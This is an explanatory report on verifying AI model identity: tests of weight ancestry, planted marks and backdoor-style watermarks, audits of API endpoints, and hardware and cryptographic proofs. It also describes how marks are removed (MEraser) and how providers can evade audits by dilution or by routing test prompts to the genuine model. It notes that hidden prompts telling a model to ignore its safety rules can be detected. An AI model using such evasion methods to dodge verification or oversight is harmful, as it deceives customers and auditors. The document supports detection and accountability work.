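If the hashes differ, the user should look for an ordinary update in the commit history before suspecting an attack. The commit dates aren't proof, because Git lets whoever makes a commit choose its date. Only the publisher can confirm that the update was genuine.

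## Tracing which model another was made from

If a publisher doesn't name a model's parent, or names a false one, someone who suspects copying has to examine the models themselves to tell whether one was made from the other or each was trained from its own random starting weights.

A hash can't show which model another was made from once any weight has changed. If someone changes the last weight of the nine-weight network from 2 to 2.001, the new file's hash resembles the old one no more than an unrelated file's hash would. Comparing the hashes shows that the files differ, but not by how much. Tests of ancestry therefore rely on traces that survive further training.

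In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers (distillation). Their tests are therefore not designed to detect distillation.

### Comparing the weights

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's reveals a lightly fine-tuned copy, but this method is easy to defeat. Swapping the first and third hidden units of the nine-weight network, along with their output weights, changes six of the nine weights but not the answers.

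Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the order of the units is arbitrary to build a test:

1. Take the same layer from both models and describe each hidden unit by its weights.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure how well the pairs keep their original order, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units.
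4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were independent. Then combine the p-values from all the layers.

Fine-tuning changes a unit's weights but leaves the unit in its place, so unit 1 in the original model usually still pairs with unit 1 in the fine-tuned one. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely. Perfect order would then occur by chance one time in six with three hidden units and one time in 3.6 million with ten, and real layers have thousands. The test therefore has a known false-positive rate, whatever data the models learned from.

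The researchers tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. Its last column measures how much the models' next-token predictions differ, on a logarithmic scale where lower values mean more similar predictions.

| Model | Made from Llama 2? | p-value | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
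| Llama 7B (the original version) | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

The test linked Llemma to Llama 2 even though Llemma's developers had trained it on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. A similar test on larger models linked the leaked Miqu to Llama 2 70B, as Mistral's chief executive had said. Comparing models' predictions is a poor way to trace ancestry, since CodeLlama's predictions differ more from its ancestor's than those of Amber, an unrelated model, do.

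To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models using the same data and method but different starting weights and data order. They applied four tests at four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

Someone who reorders the hidden units after fine-tuning can defeat this test, so the researchers designed another. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the network multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches one model's units to the other's twice, once using each set's outputs, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when making the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.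 The researchers can't prove that the test's results are exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in a model. Their program calculates the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. For unrelated models this rotation should be random, while for related ones it should be close to no rotation or a simple reordering. If each list has n numbers and the rotation gets a score of c for its closeness to a reordering, then roughly

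p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2).

The researchers replaced the vocabulary of a small Qwen model and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After 1.64 billion tokens, a test for the model's ancestry found nothing, because the new embeddings had started from zero. After all 12 billion, the same test gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ (n = 896, c = 325.9). Adding noise to two other models didn't hide their ancestry, even when it reduced their scores on a general knowledge test almost to the level of guessing.

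Such tiny p-values rule out coincidence, but not a mislabelled file or a wrong assumption in the test. The method also links models that share only their random starting weights. In an experiment with four small models, it matched those with the same starting weights even when they were trained on different data. Separate companies are unlikely to start from identical weights, but an investigator should rule out shared starting weights before alleging that someone copied a trained model.

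### Testing a model through its answers

If the suspect model is available only as a hosted service, the owner can't compare weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data instead. Language models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning, much as a palimpsest, a reused parchment, keeps traces of erased writing.

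The owner takes a sample of training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the original training. Subtracting the results of a model known to be independent removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts. If the owner shuffled the data before training, an independent model's probabilities can correlate with that order only by chance, so the p-value is exact.

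The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16), but over a million examples p would be about 10⁻²³. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting the original training data. The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model was probably trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states.

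The test also works if the service returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from the answers. Tracing is harder if the owner can't question the suspect model and has only text it may have written. One method looks for overlaps with the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original model finds the text more probable than the retrained versions do. This method gave a median p-value of about 0.001 from 640 tokens written by a 7-billion-weight model, but results varied widely. In tests on much smaller models, it stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1 per cent as many documents as the original training used.

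### Marks that owners plant

An owner can also prepare for a dispute by planting a mark in the model before releasing it. One kind is a harmless backdoor, where the owner trains the model to answer a secret, meaningless phrase with a fixed reply. *KinGuard* (2026) describes a less obvious mark, made by training the model on a special set of texts. The owner later gives a suspect model the first half of each text and measures how well it predicts the rest.

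How well a mark survives depends on the kind of mark and what happens to the model:

- **Fine-tuning.** A secret phrase often survives, because ordinary data doesn't contain it and so doesn't teach the model a different reply. But a method called MEraser, published in 2025, removed such marks with fewer than 1,000 training examples and little damage to the model.
- **Merging.** Averaging a marked model's weights with those of unmarked models can weaken the mark until the reply no longer appears. Researchers have designed special marks to withstand this.
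- **Quantisation.** Rounding changes each weight only slightly, so a well-learned reply usually survives.
- **Distillation.** The new model doesn't learn the secret reply unless someone happens to ask for it. A watermark that slightly favours certain words in every answer can carry over. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta could detect this with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5 per cent of the new model's training text had the watermark. However, Zhu and colleagues cite research in which further fine-tuning removed a watermark that a model had learned.

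Most of the favourable results come from the people who designed the marks. A mark proves little if its owner could have invented it afterwards, since anyone can search a model for odd replies and claim to have planted them. The owner can rule this out by giving a third party a hash of the secret phrase and its reply before releasing the model. Testing a suspect's model with the phrase may reveal it to the suspect, who can then block it.

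### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024 Stanford University students Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, with Mustafa Aljadery, announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* reports that they said it cost under $500 to train and performed about as well as leading closed models. A GitHub user then pointed out similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

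The most convincing evidence came from ancient Chinese texts on bamboo strips, which the MiniCPM team had scanned and annotated by hand. The team never published the data. SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that, according to Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua, Llama3-V could identify the texts and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM's model. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, because two models can reach a correct answer independently. But a model distilled from MiniCPM's answers might have made the same mistakes, so they didn't prove that anyone had copied the weights. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* adds that the differences between the two sets of weights looked like random noise centred on zero. This would be a strong sign of copying, but BestHub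 is only passing on other people's analysis.

Sharma and Garg apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's (South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*). They said that Aljadery had written the code and hadn't answered their requests for the training code or proof of originality (Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*). Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, condemned the plagiarism (TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024). The apology established that the project had used MiniCPM's work without credit, but not who had copied what.

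### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of making it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), calculates how widely the weights vary in each of four attention grids in every layer. This gives four curves per model, and the paper compares their shapes between models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

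Yoon and colleagues also showed that the curves hardly changed in several models with known parents. One was a Qwen model that Alibaba had expanded from a smaller one, much as Yoon and colleagues believed Huawei had done. They found similar patterns in other parts of Pangu. The news site TMTPost reported that Huawei's code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025).

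Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied making Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had built Pangu entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This could explain the copyright notice, because using Qwen's code doesn't require using its weights. The Decoder notes that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but that doesn't show whether the analysis was right.

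The correlation is suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence than the p-values in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Each curve has only 48 points, one per layer, and models with similar designs may develop similar curves. The comparison covered twelve models, too few to show how often unrelated ones score above 0.9. In later tests, Zhang and Goldstein found the method 99.6 per cent accurate on a collection of models with known ancestry, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that it "saturates at high values" for models of independent origin.

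The accusation remains unsettled. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin", though they say their method is "not designed to make direct accusations against any entity". Both models' weights are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison with a stronger test.

### What a match can prove

A high similarity score between two models means little unless unrelated models score lower. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean company, claimed that its competitor Upstage had made Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was that certain weights in the two models had a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent, according to KoreaTechDesk. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the figure as 0.99, later explained that these weights are mostly positive and close in value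 in any model, so almost any two models would score highly. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average from its numbers changes the score to −1.

A p-value avoids this problem, but it can be mistaken for the probability that the suspect model is unrelated to the owner's. The threshold also has to be stricter when someone searches many models. If all 2.1 million models on Hugging Face were unrelated to the owner's, a search with a threshold of one in a thousand would produce about 2,100 false matches. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the expected number would be about 0.02.

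A reliable match between weights shows that two models have a common origin, but not which came first or whether both came from a third model. A claimant in court would also need dated evidence, such as training logs, intermediate checkpoints or a hash that someone else recorded before the dispute. Upstage defended itself by showing its logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government (Digital Today). A thief who took only the finished model wouldn't have the intermediate checkpoints, though a court would still have to consider whether someone had forged them.

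If the owner never released the model, a match is strong evidence that someone obtained its weights without permission, but not of who took them. If the weights were public, a match shows only that someone used them, which the licence may allow. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test could help an owner whose stolen model reappears as a hosted service, because the owner knows the order of its training data. Developers who don't want to reveal all their training data could let an outside expert check the result on part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. A negative result doesn't clear the suspect, who may have disguised the weights or distilled the model. The owner also can't test a stolen model that the thief uses only in private.

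## Checking which model answers behind an interface

Hashes, signatures and comparisons of weights all require the model file, which customers of a hosted model never receive. They send a prompt to an endpoint and get back text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. The response usually includes a model name, but the provider's software inserts that name and could insert a different one.

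Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or quantisation correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models generally identified themselves as Meta's LLaMA when the system prompt described them that way.

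### Deception, error and ordinary updates

A provider can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A quantised version takes up less memory, so the same processors can serve more customers. A smaller model also needs less computation. According to Cai and colleagues, a busy provider may also send requests to another version of the model simply because that version has spare capacity.

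A provider may knowingly sell one model under another's name, but answers can also get worse by mistake. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude. The company said in a report, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how one bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. It also cites Moonshot's checks on companies that host Kimi K2, in which some hosts' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference on a rough measure of how the model used tools. Either carelessness or cost-cutting could have caused the difference.

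A provider may also change the product around a model. When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic blamed a changed default setting, a caching bug and one line in the system prompt that lowered a test score by 3 per cent. According to *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a programmer's summary, the company ruled out the servers that run the model as a cause. Providers also replace models with newer versions, which is legitimate if they announce it. Dated names such as *gpt-5-2025-08-07* help customers tell an announced update from an unexplained change, but these names are also only labels and do not prove which model is running.

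From outside, all of this looks the same because only the answers visibly change. Testing the answers can show that an endpoint differs from a reference, but it can't show why.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. One set comes from the endpoint and the other from a reference the auditor trusts. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy on the auditor's own machine. For a closed model, it can be answers saved earlier from the same endpoint, which would reveal whether the model has changed. The test has four steps:

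1. Send the same prompts several times to the endpoint and the reference, with the same settings.
2. Measure how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets: the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the endpoint's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the sets.
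4. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones, flag the endpoint.

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red van", and the endpoint answers with "a blue car" and "a blue van". The two answers in each set share two words. Of the four combinations across the sets, two share one word and two share none, an average of 0.5. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The other two ways of dividing the four answers into sets of two give 0 and −3, so the real division gives the largest distance. But with only three possible divisions, this would happen by chance one time in three. The auditor needs many more answers to reach a conclusion.

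Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 prompts, each with a snippet of Wikipedia for the model to continue for up to 50 tokens. They tried the test on quantised and watermarked versions of five models. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, the probability that it flags a model that is different, was 77.4 per cent.

Results varied widely around the median. Many services return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. In this setting, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, but flagged an 8-bit version only 7 per cent of the time, barely more than the 5 per cent expected for an unaltered model. It always detected when another developer's model replaced Llama 3.1 8B, and detected the larger Llama 3.1 70B 75 per cent of the time.

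In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine and used a stricter threshold of 1 per cent. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

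Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the answers from Perplexity's version also varied less than those from Meta's, which a different sampling setting could explain, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity used another model. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

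### A test that resembles ordinary use

Sending the same prompt ten times creates a pattern that a dishonest provider could recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. The auditor also runs the prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model. They then score every answer by how high each of its tokens ranked in that copy's list of likely next tokens, and note where the endpoint's score falls among the other 100.

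If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks, ten in the next and so on. A different model tends to produce too many answers in some parts of the range. A standard statistical test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

The researchers compared this method with Model Equality Testing, giving each method 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of answers from a quantised model between zero and 100 per cent and averaged each method's statistical power over all the shares.

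| Quantised model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| The three 8-bit versions | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

The rank-based test detected 4-bit versions better than the other test did, though only slightly better for Llama. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. The rank-based test also detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

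The rank-based test also ignores some harmless differences. In an audit of commercial endpoints, Model Equality Testing flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21 per cent. The rank-based test flagged the endpoint only 19 per cent of the time even with the space missing. Both tests showed that Llama 3.2 3B at two other providers, Nebius and Novita, differed clearly from the reference.

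The rank-based test requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models. The researchers also didn't test it against a provider that knows the method and sends the genuine model only the prompts likely to give unusual ranks.

### How a provider can escape detection

Cai and colleagues tested several software-only methods against providers that try to avoid detection. The later version of their paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable".

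The simplest trick is to use the cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution, as opposed to substitution, where the provider replaces the model on every request. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from the original Llama 70B models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20 per cent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would flag an endpoint that served only the original model.

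A provider can also recognise test questions. Benchmarks and common questions about a model's identity are public, so the provider's software can send those prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Even when every prompt goes to the same model, benchmark scores often don't reveal quantisation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 per cent. Classifiers trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than guessing at telling quantised models from the originals, although similar classifiers could tell different companies' models apart about 98 per cent of the time.

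Token probabilities are more informative than text, but many providers don't return them. Several providers removed or restricted a setting after researchers showed that it could reveal a model's full list of probabilities.

#### Why the same weights give different answers

Comparing an endpoint's answers with those of a local copy is an unreliable check, even when both are set always to choose the most likely token. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two models, and the answers never matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B with this setting, produced 80 different answers.

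The main cause is rounding, which also complicates checks for stolen weights hidden in answers. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number it handles at once can affect the order in which it adds numbers, and so how the results are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, after which the answers differ. Some models also send each token to only a few groups of weights, and the choice of groups can depend on other customers' requests at that moment.

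Special software can prevent the same model's outputs from varying on a fixed type of processor, but customers can't make providers use it. A test therefore has to tolerate small differences in output, so it can miss a slightly altered model.

### Audits since 2025

Karvonen and colleagues audited five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They asked for the most likely token at each step, collected about 500,000 tokens from each provider, and measured how far these departed from the choices of their own copy of the model. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit weights it advertised, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra probably came from an older chat template.

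Honest providers also choose their own temperature (how much randomness to allow), repetition penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by first finding the temperature that best fits all the answers together, then counting the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give. The auditor flags the endpoint if it produces more of these than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations did. For one model with short answers, the limit was seven out of 200.

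The researchers tested 26 endpoints they considered honest, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. They judged honesty mainly from the providers' own documentation, so this figure assumes the documentation was true. When another model supplied 10 per cent of the answers, 200 requests detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 and also needed two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test detected none of these mixtures after the researchers calibrated them to accept the same legitimate settings.

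The method still has weaknesses. When answers were long, it almost never detected the previous version of Qwen, served from the developer's own platform. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed when answers were short. One endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79 to 99 per cent of audits.

Two other methods avoid comparing ordinary text. *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model a set of tools and compares which ones it chooses, since these choices depend less on the provider's system prompt. It detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ most. It detected all 155 substitutions and raised no alarm on 16 genuine endpoints. It needs only the official endpoint as a reference, so it also works for closed models.

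#### Resellers

The most worrying results come from resellers that offer closed models cheaply or in countries where the owners don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They audited eight models on each of three services, using a program that identifies models by their answers to special questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion weights.

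In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would have flagged about one of the 24 endpoints if all of them had served the advertised model. But in four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller wouldn't save money that way, so some of these cases may be errors by the program or by the reseller.

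Substitution also doesn't easily explain the largest loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 per cent of a set of medical questions right through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. Yet the program identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues say the cause can't be determined from such results. Even if the model was genuine, a researcher who used it through these resellers would have published misleading results about it.

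### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the start-up OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned Llama model that was supposed to notice and correct its own mistakes. He presented it as the world's best open-weight model and, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, credited its success to training data from the company Glaive AI. Outside testers couldn't reproduce the published scores with the weights on Hugging Face.

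According to Geeky Gadgets, Shumer said that someone had mixed up the weights during the upload, and testers got access to a private endpoint instead. Some users then accused him of passing their requests on to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In gileneo's *Report*, a Hugging Face discussion, one of them pointed to how the endpoint split text into tokens, how it handled a special tag, and a system message it had revealed. Another user blamed a faulty connection through OpenRouter.

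On 10 September Shumer acknowledged the doubts and promised an explanation. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, admitted that the benchmark scores hadn't been reproducible (Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*). He later published a post-mortem that gave an innocent explanation. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* reports that many people remained sceptical. It also reports that Shumer welcomed Chaudhary's openness and said he was still checking the model himself.

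The public files clearly didn't perform as announced, but it isn't clear that anyone intended to deceive. A hash would have identified the uploaded files but not the model behind the private endpoint. Comparing answers from the files and the endpoint could have shown that the models differed, but a difference would fit both Shumer's account of a faulty upload and his critics' claim about Claude.

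### Stronger proofs

A provider can offer better evidence of which model it runs than the model's text output. The methods differ in cost and in whom the customer has to trust.

#### Signed by the hardware

Remote attestation can show which model produced an answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which protected hardware calculates a hash of the weights and signs it. For each answer, the hardware then signs a hash that covers the system prompt, the input, the signed model hash and the output. If the hardware attested only when the server started, the provider could still send some requests to another machine. Signing every answer separately is slow, so the hardware can combine the hashes of many answers and sign them all at once.

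For an open-weight model, customers can compare the signed hash with one they calculate from the public files. The owner of a closed model would have to publish a hash, and customers would have to trust that it belongs to the advertised model.

Cai and colleagues measured how much protected hardware slowed Llama 3 8B on one H100 processor. The server produced 3 per cent fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15 per cent fewer with a single request. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the same type of processor, which shrank as the workload grew. They also ran Llama 2 70B in the protected mode of general-purpose processors. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attestation added no further delay in tests with Llama 3.1 8B.

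The customer has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine, who could forge attestations using attacks such as TEE.fail. The design in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) requires trust in less of the hardware. An ordinary graphics processor does the heavy calculations, and a protected area on another processor checks its results.

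#### Running a sample again

An auditor with the weights can also repeat some of the provider's calculations, as in the proposal for detecting stolen weights hidden in answers. If the provider reveals its random seeds, the auditor can work out which token the genuine model would have produced at each position. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, about 300 tokens were enough to recognise a 4-bit version almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took thousands of tokens to detect.

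This works well against dilution if the auditor picks which answers to check at random after they have been generated. If 10 per cent of answers come from another model, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 99.5 per cent of the time. The provider does no extra computation, and the auditor can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the provider generated it. The largest model in the tests had 30 billion weights.

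Customers can do this with open-weight models, but only the owner, or an auditor the owner trusts with the weights, can do it with a closed one. Most providers would also have to start revealing their seeds and their exact method of choosing tokens. Without a seed, customers can still ask for the most likely token each time, as in the audit of five providers. However, a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for those requests.

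Providers can also save a short summary of the model's internal calculations for the auditor to check. *TOPLOC* (2025) needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and reports detecting changed models, prompts and precision without error. But Karvonen and colleagues say its fixed threshold fails for small changes such as quantisation. Their own version recognised 4-bit weights from two tokens. These summaries show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

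#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it calculated an answer correctly while keeping the weights secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights. For each answer, it produces a proof that those weights, applied to the input, give that output. The customer has to trust the mathematics, the program that checks the proof, and the link between the commitment and the model's name, but not the provider or its hardware.

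Producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated an answer takes a very long time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama 2 7B. Producing one proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. For Llama 2 13B, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds per token, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once, but its published proof sizes are for networks that represent each token with at most 768 numbers. Modern language models use 4,096 or more.

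Two newer methods are much faster because they offer weaker guarantees or rely on stronger assumptions. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to all the intermediate results of a calculation and reveal a few that the customer picks at random. On Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. A provider that cheats may pass any single check but is unlikely to pass many. If each check had only a 1 per cent chance of catching it, 300 checks would catch it 95 per cent of the time. The method therefore suits providers that have something to lose if they are caught.

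Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, split the work of running an open-weight model between two servers. The customer can check the result, and neither server learns the question, as long as the two don't cooperate. The customer also relies on information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. To use Llama 2 70B, the customer needs 179 MB of local storage instead of 140 GB, and the servers do no more work than usual.

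| Method | Whom or what the customer must trust | Measured cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | 3–15% fewer tokens per second on a graphics processor | 70 billion weights, on general-purpose processors |
| Running a sample again | Whoever runs the reference copy | One fast pass over each sampled answer | 30 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the published commitment | 388 seconds per proof for 7 billion weights | 13 billion |
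| Random checks of intermediate results | That the risk of being caught deters the provider | 5.8 ms to commit, 12.4 ms to check | 7 billion |
| Two servers | That the servers don't cooperate, and the owner's published information | 179 MB of storage, no extra work for the servers | 70 billion |

The largest models measured in these studies, listed in the table, are all far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Size may not be the main obstacle for attestation, since its relative overhead shrinks when servers are busy. But large models run on many processors at once, and the whole group would need protection. Every method in the table also needs the provider's cooperation, except the limited check in which customers ask for the most likely token. If a provider refuses, its customers are left with statistical tests of its answers.

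## Finding and withdrawing copies

An auditor can test which model is running at an endpoint only if they know the endpoint exists. Anyone who wants to withdraw a model also has to deal with unreported copies. They can try to locate a copy, which means finding out which machine holds it and who controls that machine. They can also try to cut off access, which stops people from using the copy but doesn't destroy it, or to destroy the copy so that nobody can recover the weights from it.

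Ending access to a model, finding its copies and having the authority to get them deleted are each possible without the others. A company can switch off a hosted model within minutes and keep the weights. A researcher can find a model running on a stranger's computer but has no right to delete it. A court can order a company to destroy a model without knowing how many copies exist.

### What download counts measure

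Hugging Face shows a download count for each model, but one download can lead to hundreds of running copies or none. A company that downloads Kimi K3 once and copies it to five data centres adds one to the count. An automated software test that requests a model every hour adds 8,760 a year, even if the model never answers a prompt. The site counts requests for certain small files, usually the configuration file, so a program that only checks for updates can also raise the total.

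The hub's download count leaves out copies that people get from other hubs, file-sharing networks or a colleague's hard drive. Volunteers publish quantised versions in separate repositories, which have their own counts. The hub also has no record of when people delete their copies. A rising count is a sign of growing interest in a model, but it can't be used to calculate how many copies are in use.

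### Scanning the internet for model servers

A scan gives more direct evidence. The scanning program sends a short request to a very large number of internet addresses and records which ones respond like a model server. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which maps the internet, to scan for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

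The 175,000 servers were not necessarily all running at once. Of these hosts, 36 per cent appeared in the scans only once. About 23,000 hosts (13 per cent) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. Home internet addresses often change, so some machines may have been counted more than once. For anyone worried about misuse, the most useful figure may be the count of about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87 per cent of the time on average.

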